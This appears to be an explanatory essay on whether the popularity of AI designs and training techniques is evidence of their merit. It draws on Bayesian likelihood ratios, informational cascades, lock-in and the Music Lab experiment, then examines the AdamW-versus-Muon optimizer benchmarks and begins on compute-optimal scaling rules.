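# Whether the prevalence of AI designs and training techniques is evidence of their merit

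## What a count of adopters can and cannot show

AI developers choose among many designs and training techniques and can rarely test them all, so they look at what other developers use. If most published models contain a certain component, an engineer will tend to assume that it is good. Buyers reason in the same way from download figures, regulators from common industry practice, and forecasters from the designs that dominate today. They all infer how good something is from how common it is. This inference can be sound or almost worthless, depending mostly on how the adopters came to choose the design or technique.

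Prevalence, adoption success and merit are different quantities. *Prevalence* is how often a design, technique or system occurs in a stated population, such as published models, downloads or user queries. *Adoption success* is the rate at which people copy, keep or deploy it; writers who borrow from evolutionary biology call this fitness. *Merit* is how well it serves a stated goal compared with the available alternatives. Merit depends on the goal, so the best model for translating contracts may be a poor choice for a phone with little memory.

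A design or technique can easily rank high on one of these quantities and low on another. A training method that one company keeps secret may beat every published method but have no prevalence among published models. A chatbot released last week may be gaining most new users while still handling a tiny share of all queries, so its adoption success is high and its prevalence is low. A chatbot that flatters people may keep more users than a blunter rival that gets more answers right, so it has more adoption success but, if the goal is accuracy, less merit.

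### Counting tests instead of adopters

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the inference an exact form. Take two options, A and B, one of which is better for the goal in question. The odds that A is the better one, after an observer sees the count of adopters, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = (probability of this count if A is better) ÷ (probability of this count if B is better)

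A count is therefore evidence for A only to the extent that it would be less likely if A were the worse option. If the count would be equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about merit.

Suppose that twenty developers each run a private test that picks the better option with probability 0.7. Each adopts whatever its own test favours, without knowing what the others did, and fifteen end up with A. If A is better, any particular pattern of fifteen As and five Bs has probability 0.7¹⁵ × 0.3⁵. If B is better, the same pattern has probability 0.3¹⁵ × 0.7⁵. The number of possible patterns is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

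(0.7/0.3)¹⁵ × (0.3/0.7)⁵ = (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800.

That evidence is strong enough that an observer who had given A a 1% chance would now have to give it about 98%.

The exponent, 10, is the number of adopters minus the number of non-adopters, fifteen minus five. The formula gives the same ratio for ten adopters out of ten and for 55 out of 100. But if a hundred developers really had tests of this quality, about seventy of them should have chosen the better option, so a result as low as 55 is a reason to doubt the figure of 0.7 before drawing any conclusion about A.

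Suppose instead that one developer runs the test and the other nineteen copy the result. All twenty choose A with probability 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if B is. The likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the nineteen copies add nothing to it. If the twenty fall into four groups, each with one tester whom the rest copy, and all four groups choose A, the ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate tests behind the count. Biologists who compare related species correct for shared ancestry for much the same reason.

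Developers can also lose their independence without copying anyone. Suppose all twenty test on the same public benchmark, which has a one in ten chance of favouring the worse option. If it does, each private test points the wrong way with probability 0.7. The fifteen-to-five split then supports the majority's choice by only about 9 to 1, because the developers may all have made the same mistake. With a thousand developers the ratio would still be 9 to 1, since an observer can at most learn from the count which option the benchmark favours.

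The sum depends on two further assumptions. The first is that developers tested for the thing the observer cares about. If they were comparing costs, their agreement is evidence about cost. The second is that each developer could have chosen either option, which is false where a default or a restricted set of choices determined what they used.

### Informational cascades

A developer may copy a single tester outright, but more often it runs some test of its own and also looks at what others have done. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this situation with people who choose one after another. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the private evidence behind them, and nobody values conformity for its own sake. A cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to follow the earlier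 choices regardless of their own evidence.

Each test is still right with probability 0.7. The first developer follows its test, so the second can work out the result from the first's choice. If the second developer's own result agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose both have chosen A, and the third developer's test favours B. The probability of two As in a row is

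- if A is better, 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595
- if B is better, 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

where the halves stand for the coin toss. The two earlier choices therefore favour A by about 3.05 to 1, while the third developer's own test favours B by 2.33 to 1. A still comes out ahead, at roughly 1.3 to 1, and the third developer sensibly ignores its test. But it would have chosen A whatever the test showed, so its choice carries no information for the fourth developer, who faces exactly the same sum. So does everyone after that.

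If the first two developers disagree, which happens with probability 0.21, their choices cancel and the third starts afresh. The chance that everyone ends up following the better option is therefore

0.595 × (1 + 0.21 + 0.21² + …) = 0.595/0.79 ≈ 75%,

and the chance of a herd on the worse option is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. Near-unanimity among any number of developers is worth only about 3 to 1. Two developers who tested independently and agreed would be better evidence, at (7/3)² or 5.4 to 1.

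Starting from even odds, an observer's confidence in A can differ a good deal with the history behind the count:

| How twenty developers chose | What the observer sees | Likelihood ratio for A | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 15 choose A | about 4,800 | 99.98% |
| Separate tests on one benchmark, with a 10% chance that it misleads | 15 choose A | about 9 | 90% |
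| One after another, in a cascade | nearly all choose A | about 3 | 75% |
| All copy one tester | 20 choose A | about 2.3 | 70% |

Better tests make herding toward the wrong choice less likely but do not rule it out. When each test is right nine times in ten, people still herd toward the wrong choice in about 6% of cases. Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when the private tests are barely better than guessing, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

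The 25% figure comes from a simplified model in which people choose in a fixed order, have tests of equal quality and do not talk to each other. The last condition matters a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this model with one in which people can see their predecessors' evidence as well as their actions. In that version, every new result joins a shared pool, and a long enough run of contrary results will eventually reverse people's behaviour. AI developers add to such a pool when they publish an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and measures the change in performance. When they publish only the finished design, readers see what the developers chose without the evidence for it, which is closer to the cascade.

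Cascades are also fragile. A whole industry may be relying on the evidence of its first two members, so a small amount of new public information can reverse its choice, which is how the model explains fads. A common technique that has held up under a good deal of new public testing is therefore better supported by evidence than an equally common one that nobody has re-examined.

### Increasing returns and the QWERTY dispute

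In a cascade, the worth of each option is fixed and people misjudge it. But an option can also become more valuable because other people use it, which economists call *increasing returns* to adoption. A programming tool with many users gains bug fixes, tutorials and experienced staff, so a newcomer may be right to prefer it to a tool with a better design.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the standard model. Two kinds of adopter arrive in random order. One kind naturally prefers technique A and the other prefers B, but both gain more from a technique the more people have already adopted it. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a version with numbers. At the outset, the first kind gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the second kind gets the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add 1 to its payoff.

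At first, everyone follows personal taste, and each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once A is more than twenty ahead, its popularity outweighs the taste for B, so even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. One of the two is certain to get that far ahead eventually, and each is equally likely to do so. The winner takes the whole market, but its victory is evidence only of the order in which people arrived.

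In that version, neither technique is better for everyone, but Puffert gives a second set of payoffs in which one is better once widely used. Every adopter now gets 10 from A at the start, rising by 1 for every ten people who have adopted A, and 4 from B, rising by 3 for every ten who have adopted B. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B still has no users and gives only 4. After ninety adoptions, A gives the next person 19, whereas B would give 31 if those ninety had chosen it instead. Universal use of A shows that A was the better choice for the first adopter, but it is not evidence about which technique is better once widely used, since the likelihood ratio on that question is 1.

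Arthur observed that historians tend to see that one technology won and then look for reasons it was superior. He held that this reasoning is valid where returns to adoption are constant or diminishing. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because the good dam sites run out, so wider adoption makes it less attractive. Where returns increase with adoption, superiority can be a result of adoption as well as a cause.

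The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines without typebars did not need the arrangement, and some put ten of the most useful letters in the home row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

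David's explanation is touch typing, which instructors taught on QWERTY machines from its introduction in the late 1880s. Employers bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. The result is *lock-in*, in which an option persists because switching would cost each adopter more than the better alternative would repay. As proof that a better alternative existed, David cited the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, and US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the efficiency gain reportedly paid for retraining within ten days of full-time work.

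Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, rejected this. They reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the history of competition between keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good a design as any alternative. Puffert, who is sympathetic to David, concedes that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at two to six percent at most. He also reports an estimate of about ten percent from the ergonomist Donald Norman. Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that switching would not pay appears to stand. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their settings.

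One step in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument infers merit from adoption. They reasoned that QWERTY must have been the most effective system on offer because early manufacturers competed hard on the features of their machines and increasingly backed it. Puffert calls this plausible but finds no direct evidence for it, since QWERTY could equally have attracted new customers because more typists were trained on it. The keyboard's spread is consistent with both explanations. The typing studies do provide some evidence about merit, and they suggest that the loss from using QWERTY, if there is one, is small.

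Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis, in later work, raised a more general objection to Arthur's model. They argued that people can see a bad outcome coming and have an incentive to prevent it. The owner of technique B could sell below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. The objection is fair for products with owners and a foreseeable future, but Arthur had assumed techniques that are open to all and have no owner to promote them, as is true of many published training methods. Puffert adds that foresight is usually poor when a technique is new, which is when early adopters are choosing.

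Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example than QWERTY of an inferior design that survived. They ran on the railways until the middle of the twentieth century, and the fact that almost everyone used them was not evidence that they were good. According to figures that Puffert takes from the historian Peter Scott, replacing the wagons and the equipment around them would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other owners held many of the wagons and had legal rights to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until a large share of the fleet had changed.

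### Random copying

An option can become common even when people copy one another at random, with no test and no advantage to being in the majority. Chance gains and losses accumulate, so some options become very popular and most disappear. Geneticists call the corresponding process in genes *drift*.

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) compared a model of this kind with data on first names, archaeological pottery and patent applications. In all three, a few variants were very common and many were rare, following a power law, which random copying also produces. The paper concluded that cultural and economic choices are often value-neutral. That is a bold conclusion to draw from the shape of a distribution, since other processes can also generate power laws. The match shows that merit is not needed to explain the pattern, but merit may still have played a part.

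A more cautious approach is to use the model as a baseline. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that drift accounted for changes in the popularity of breeds in the United States over fifty years, apart from some large swings in particular breeds, which therefore call for another explanation.

Even a slight preference can outweigh chance when the population is large. Suppose 100 developers are split evenly between A and B. At each step, one random developer drops its option and copies another random developer, until all hold the same one. The better option wins half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If each user of the better option is instead 1% more likely than other developers to be copied, that option takes over in about 62% of runs, and the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. With 1,000 developers and the same 1% edge, it takes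 over in more than 99% of runs, and the ratio is about 145 to 1. But an edge in being copied is evidence of merit only if developers favor the option that works better and not, say, the one with the more famous inventor.

### The Music Lab experiment

It is hard to tell how much of a real technology's success was luck, because history runs only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times. They built a website where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

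The website randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of bands and songs. In the social-influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The website divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable audiences, so any difference between them had to come from chance and from people's influence on one another. A song's share of downloads in the independent condition served as the measure of its quality.

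Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much harder to overlook.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. A song's share of downloads also varied more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second version. Better songs did better on average. The best seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did extremely well, but almost any other result could occur. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, since one of them might dominate the market in one world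 and do only moderately well in another.

A place near the top of a popularity table is decent evidence that an option is not among the worst, but poor evidence that it is better than the option a few places below. Even a wide gap between first and fifth place is weak evidence that the first is better, because social influence widens such gaps by itself.

The experiment measured quality by what this audience liked when they couldn't see others' choices. That is a reasonable standard for songs but a weaker one for software, because users may like software that performs badly. The setting was also artificial, and Salganik and colleagues think the experiment understates social influence because a real market adds advertising, reviews and media attention. The findings seem to hold beyond one group of teenagers, since Salganik and Watts (2009) obtained similar results from participants who differed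 considerably in demographics, behaviour and preferences.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters falsified the counts by inverting the songs' true popularity, then let 12,207 participants carry on from there. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole. A published download count can therefore partly cause the downloads that follow it.

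## AdamW and Muon, a dominant optimizer and its challenger

Adam and its refined version AdamW are *optimizers*, the rules by which training software adjusts a model. They had dominated deep learning for nearly a decade when *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared them with newer methods. During that time, researchers had published many rivals, often claiming that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. If those claims were right, AdamW stayed popular mostly out of habit. Optimizers are a good test of whether prevalence reflects merit because researchers can swap one for another and leave the rest of the training run unchanged.

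### How the two optimizers work

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. During training it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a batch of text, and a number called the *loss* measures how bad the predictions were. The software then computes the *gradient*, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in each parameter. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter against its gradient by the gradient's size times a constant called the *learning rate*, η.

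AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, gives the full rule. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, and writing g for the latest gradient and w for the parameter, it is

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × m/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. The factor λ, called *weight decay*, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so a parameter with a steady gradient of 100 and one with a steady gradient of 0.01 both move by about η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

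AdamW treats every parameter separately, although most parameters in a language model belong to large matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, works on each matrix as a whole. Its momentum M is a running average of the matrix's gradients. One can write M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains M's strengths in those directions, called *singular values*. Muon *orthogonalizes* the momentum, which means that it discards the strengths and moves the parameters along UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions cannot dominate the update.

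Finding U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales M down to a standard size, calls the result X, and repeats one step, usually five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) uses constants that turn a singular value σ into 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵ at each step of Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration. After five steps, singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.68 and 0.71.

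Models listed as "Muon models" are also partly trained with AdamW. Muon updates the matrices inside the network, while AdamW updates the tables that convert tokens to numbers, the output layer and some smaller parts. In the smaller of the two language models that Akhtar and colleagues trained, Muon updated only about 27% of the parameters.

### AdamW against older methods

AdamW has a clear advantage over the optimizers that came before it. In *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, Orvieto and Gower (2025) trained over 1,300 language models to compare Adam with simpler methods. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's predictions leave open, so lower is better. After careful tuning, models with 160 million parameters reached a perplexity of 21.86 with Adam, 53.62 with plain SGD, and 33.40 with SGD and the more effective of two ways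 of capping large updates.

The closest competitor was Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient and needs half as much memory as Adam for its averages. Its perplexity of 23.23 closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. But Adam matched Signum's result with three quarters of the training budget. That is a large saving when a run costs millions of dollars, so developers were right to prefer Adam to these methods, whatever their reasons.

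### Weak baselines

Careful testing found much smaller gains from AdamW's newer rivals than earlier papers had claimed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed a twofold speedup for Muon, Sophia, MARS and several other methods, and a threefold speedup for Dion. In the new tests, no method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

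A speedup of 1.4 here means that AdamW would have needed 1.4 times as much training text as its rival to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues estimated this by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of text and finding the amount at which the curve matched the rival's loss.

They tuned every optimizer by the same procedure. Starting from settings close to those its inventors recommended, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length, and for six more they searched only over the settings whose best values had shifted between combinations. For the largest models, they chose settings with a formula fitted to the earlier results. A full search at that size confirmed the formula for AdamW, so AdamW's settings there are better verified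 than its rivals'.

Much of the earlier advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. At least five papers had used the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as their baseline. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A rival that seemed to double AdamW's speed might therefore have had no advantage. Because the papers shared a baseline, they were also not independent tests.

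The Sophia experiments used a properly tuned learning rate for AdamW. But the code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models under 0.5 billion parameters.

A comparison can still be unfair when both optimizers use identical settings. The optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Stopping a run early can also mislead, because developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training and the ranking may then change. Early results tend to overstate Muon's performance in particular. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a small model trained on Shakespeare at a constant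 learning rate, Muon cut the loss rapidly for 500 steps and then stalled at a fairly high level.

Muon's remaining advantage shrank as models grew. Wen and colleagues found that the best methods were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon's lower loss no longer led to higher scores, and the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on ten standard tests while the Muon model averaged 66.98. From a curve fitted to sixteen runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if training used about 20 tokens per parameter.

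### Why two careful benchmarks disagree

Semenov and colleagues were just as thorough, training about 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 hours of processor time, but they ranked the optimizers differently. At 720 million parameters, the best were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces random noise in the gradient. Muon ranked lower. With small batches, its original version did worse than AdamW, though applying weight decay to all parameters helped a great deal.

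Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in their most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen's team never used fewer than 400,000. The difference reflects hardware. Wen's team had 128 Google chips, equivalent to about twelve NVIDIA H100s, and needed large batches to keep them all busy. Semenov's team appears to have used one to eight H100s, which are better suited to small batches. Gradients from small batches are noisier, so methods that average out noise should have an advantage when batches are small.

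That explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with small batches and improved greatly with larger ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Their 720-million-parameter runs also used batches of a million tokens, which should have favored Muon. For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. They had found that the best learning rates at a similar size were two to eight times higher than those Semenov and colleagues chose, and they gave Muon a separate rate for the token tables. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two parties, and nobody appears to have rerun the disputed comparison with both sets of settings.

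The two groups do agree that some newer methods, MARS among them, beat AdamW at these sizes.

### Larger models and larger batches

Developers of the most capable models use far more chips than either group, and they need large batches to keep those chips busy. Beyond some size, though, a larger batch saves little time because the model learns less from each token. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon remains data-efficient at batch sizes well beyond those where AdamW starts to lose efficiency.

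In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA by comparing AdamW with Muon and SOAP on models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, with batches of 25 to 100 million tokens. SOAP rotates each matrix's gradient into directions that are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, which performed worse at larger batch sizes. The researchers hypothesize that the falling noise in the gradient disrupts AdamW's second average, v.

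The cleanest comparison is between two models with 30 billion parameters, one trained with each optimizer, on 3 trillion tokens at the same batch size. Muon scored 2.9 points higher on the average of two mathematics tests and half a point higher on commonsense reasoning, and the two were level on coding. At 72 billion parameters, Muon scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on mathematics. The batch size in that Muon run was also gradually increased to twice that of the AdamW run, which had no such increase, so the optimizer may not account for the whole difference.

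These results count against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, although they come from much larger batches. They do not show how large Muon's advantage is when each optimizer has its own best settings, because Khona and colleagues did not tune each one separately. Instead, they rescaled learning rates known to work so that all three optimizers changed the parameters by the same average amount.

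The same experiments show why caution toward a new optimizer can be reasonable. The standard version of SOAP, which recalculates its directions only about every ten steps, caused temporary disturbances in training a model with 621 million parameters, and training broke down at 8 billion. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by recalculating at every step with the latest gradient, but a developer who had adopted SOAP because of small tests could have lost an expensive run.

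### Counting time and tuning as well as data

Developers pay for computing time, and an optimizer that needs less data may take longer per step. Akhtar and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon on both data and computing time, using a single NVIDIA chip to train language models of 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 candidate settings for each optimizer on each task, then ran the chosen settings five times from matched starting points.

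With equal data, Muon ended with a lower test loss in all twenty pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW's loss on the two language models, averaged over training, was 7.0% and 3.4% lower. The optimizer step took 56% to 70% of training time for Muon and 6% to 9% for AdamW, and Muon processed 38% and 47% as many language tokens per second as AdamW. To match AdamW's loss on language in the same time, Muon would have had to reach it with less than half the data.

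Those timings come from an unoptimized version of Muon on very small models, and Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying them to large ones. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good engineering can keep the extra time per step below 10%. But at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's saving in data was also about 10%, so that much extra time would cancel the benefit.

| Comparison | Largest language model | What the researchers held equal | Result |
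|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | Data, with extensive tuning | Muon ahead, by about 1.1 times at the largest size |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | Data, with extensive tuning | AdEMAMix and MARS ahead of Muon |
| Khona and colleagues | 72 billion | Data and average size of update | Muon and SOAP ahead of AdamW on loss |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 33.6 million | Data | Muon ahead |
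| Akhtar and colleagues | 33.6 million | Measured time | AdamW ahead on language |

Limited tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. If a developer could try only one of the 23 candidates, picked at random, the average loss would be 13.7% worse than the best candidate's for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, both gaps fell below 1%. These figures depend on which candidates the researchers included. They also cover tuning at only one size, and Muon's settings may transfer more easily between sizes. Wen and colleagues found that only the learning rate needed to change with scale for Muon, compared with four settings for AdamW.

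The best choice therefore depends on the user. A student with one chip and no time for tuning has good reason to use AdamW, while a company that trains on thousands of chips has good reason to consider Muon. A count of users that includes both groups will mostly reflect the larger one.

### How adoption itself improves an optimizer

Some of AdamW's advantages result from its popularity, as happens with any technology that has increasing returns. The most important is software. A large model does not fit on one chip, so training programs split each matrix into pieces and spread them across many chips. This suits AdamW, which can update any piece without the rest. Muon needs the whole matrix, so the chips must first exchange their pieces, and in simple versions every chip then repeats the same orthogonalization. *DMuon* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) reports that the exchange and the orthogonalization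 together can take more than twice as long as processing the text and computing the gradient.

The robotics team's program assigns each matrix to one chip, which computes the update once and sends out the result. The team reports that complete training steps became 1.5 to 3 times as fast as with ordinary versions of Muon, and came close to AdamW's speed. NVIDIA also reports only a very small loss of speed with Muon in its own training software. Both want people to use their products, but they agree that most of the delay was avoidable. Muon became faster after several developers took an interest in it, with no change to its mathematics. An earlier timing test would have measured the neglect of Muon's software as well as the quality of its update rule.

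Popularity also produces shared knowledge about settings, which lets a newcomer skip much of the tuning, but standard settings can be poor. Language-model developers commonly set AdamW's β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95. Orvieto and Gower found this clearly worse than the best choice for models of about 410 million parameters and recommend making the two equal, whereas Semenov and colleagues got better results in long runs by raising β₂ to 0.999. AdamW itself had been compared with other optimizers for years, but many users seem to have taken its settings from earlier recipes. Knowledge about AdamW also helps developers who use Muon. Khona and colleagues used a rescaling technique from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that lets developers derive a learning rate for Muon from one that works for AdamW.

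*Fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, may give AdamW a third advantage. If a model fine-tunes best with the optimizer that first trained it, the large stock of AdamW models gives people a reason to keep using AdamW. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found support for this in models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Models first trained with AdamW adapted better with AdamW than with Muon, but neither optimizer was consistently better for models first trained with Muon.

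Their main finding is more damaging to Muon. They measured how well each model learned a new task and how much it forgot of its original training text. The Muon models did better after short initial training, but the AdamW models did better after long training, even though Muon had always reached the lower loss before fine-tuning. On one set of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at only 10 in the largest. If this trend continues, the usual benchmarks, which measure only the loss from initial training, overstate Muon's value to anyone who will fine-tune the model.

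Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found much less reason for concern. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps, then fine-tuned each with the same seven mixtures. Using the same optimizer throughout reduced forgetting but did not improve scores on six standard tests. They also fine-tuned six published models of up to 14 billion parameters that had been trained with AdamW. Fine-tuning with Muon gave higher scores on five of them, but the difference was clear only for Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The existing stock of AdamW models therefore seems a weak reason to stay with AdamW.

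Their data weakly suggest that matching the two optimizers matters more after longer training. With eight times as much initial training text, models initially trained with AdamW averaged 22.0 after fine-tuning with AdamW and 21.9 with Muon. Those initially trained with Muon averaged 24.7 after fine-tuning with AdamW and 27.6 with Muon. Fine-tuning with Muon worked better only for models initially trained with Muon. These models also scored well ahead overall, contrary to what Li and colleagues would predict for models of this size. However, one team used broad instruction data and test scores, while the other used narrower datasets and loss. It is still unclear which result applies to the largest commercial models.

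### How quickly developers responded

AdamW's prevalence was good evidence that it beat the older methods. It was also better evidence than the published claims that some rivals were twice as fast, since careful tests found none that were. But it was poor evidence that AdamW was the best method available, since several rivals outperformed it by smaller margins.

Habit is easiest to see with NAdamW, a 2016 variant of AdamW that estimates each gradient slightly differently. It treats every parameter separately, so it doesn't need the new software that Muon does. Wen and colleagues measured the same speedup of about 1.1 times for both at 1.2 billion parameters, yet they could name only one major model that had abandoned AdamW, and that one used Muon. Developers probably lost little by sticking with AdamW out of habit. The NAdamW model did no better than the AdamW model on the ten tests, and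 a gain of that size is hard to notice without tuning that few people do.

Matrix-based methods took longer to catch on than Muon's quick rise suggests. Shampoo, which SOAP builds on, dates from 2018. Muon appeared in 2024, and Moonshot AI used a variant of it for Kimi K2, a very large open model, in 2025. Shen and colleagues list three more examples from 2026, all from Chinese developers: GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash. But Ranganath still described AdamW in 2026 as the reference optimizer for most language-model training. None of these accounts cover developers who keep their methods secret.

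Muon gained its first large adopter within about a year, which is fast given that the public evidence was weak. Moonshot AI had run its own tests and reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Wen and colleagues criticize that comparison because it used the same settings for both optimizers, covered only one ratio of data to model size and judged some runs before they had finished. Independent results for models with tens of billions of parameters came later. If the developers of the other three models each ran private tests at full scale, their choices are substantial evidence for Muon. If they relied on Moonshot AI's success, the four models together provide little more evidence than a single test.

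## The training-length rule that large language models followed until 2022

A developer must decide how to split its computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. From 2020 to early 2022, nearly all developers of the largest published language models built very large models and trained each on about 300 billion tokens, mostly because of a single analysis. They wanted the lowest loss their budgets allowed, but much smaller models trained on much more text would have achieved a lower loss with the same computing power.

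### Splitting a budget between size and text

To process one token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many again. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about

C ≈ 6ND

operations. If the budget C is fixed, doubling the size of the model halves the text it can read. A very small model can't absorb much of what it reads, while a very large one runs out of budget before it has learned much, so the best split lies somewhere in between.

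Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best amount of training text in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the computing budget. A developer with ten times the budget should therefore make its model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text.

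Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, after training over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. In their most direct method, they fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest final loss. They also compared the losses of different models at each point in training, and fitted a formula to the results:

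L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, A/N^α is the penalty for limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited text. For a fixed C = 6ND, the size that minimizes L is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). The three methods gave exponents of 0.46 to 0.50 for size and 0.50 to 0.54 for text, so the two should grow at about the same rate. This became a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

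The published models of the time were far below that ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues list these sizes and training lengths, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
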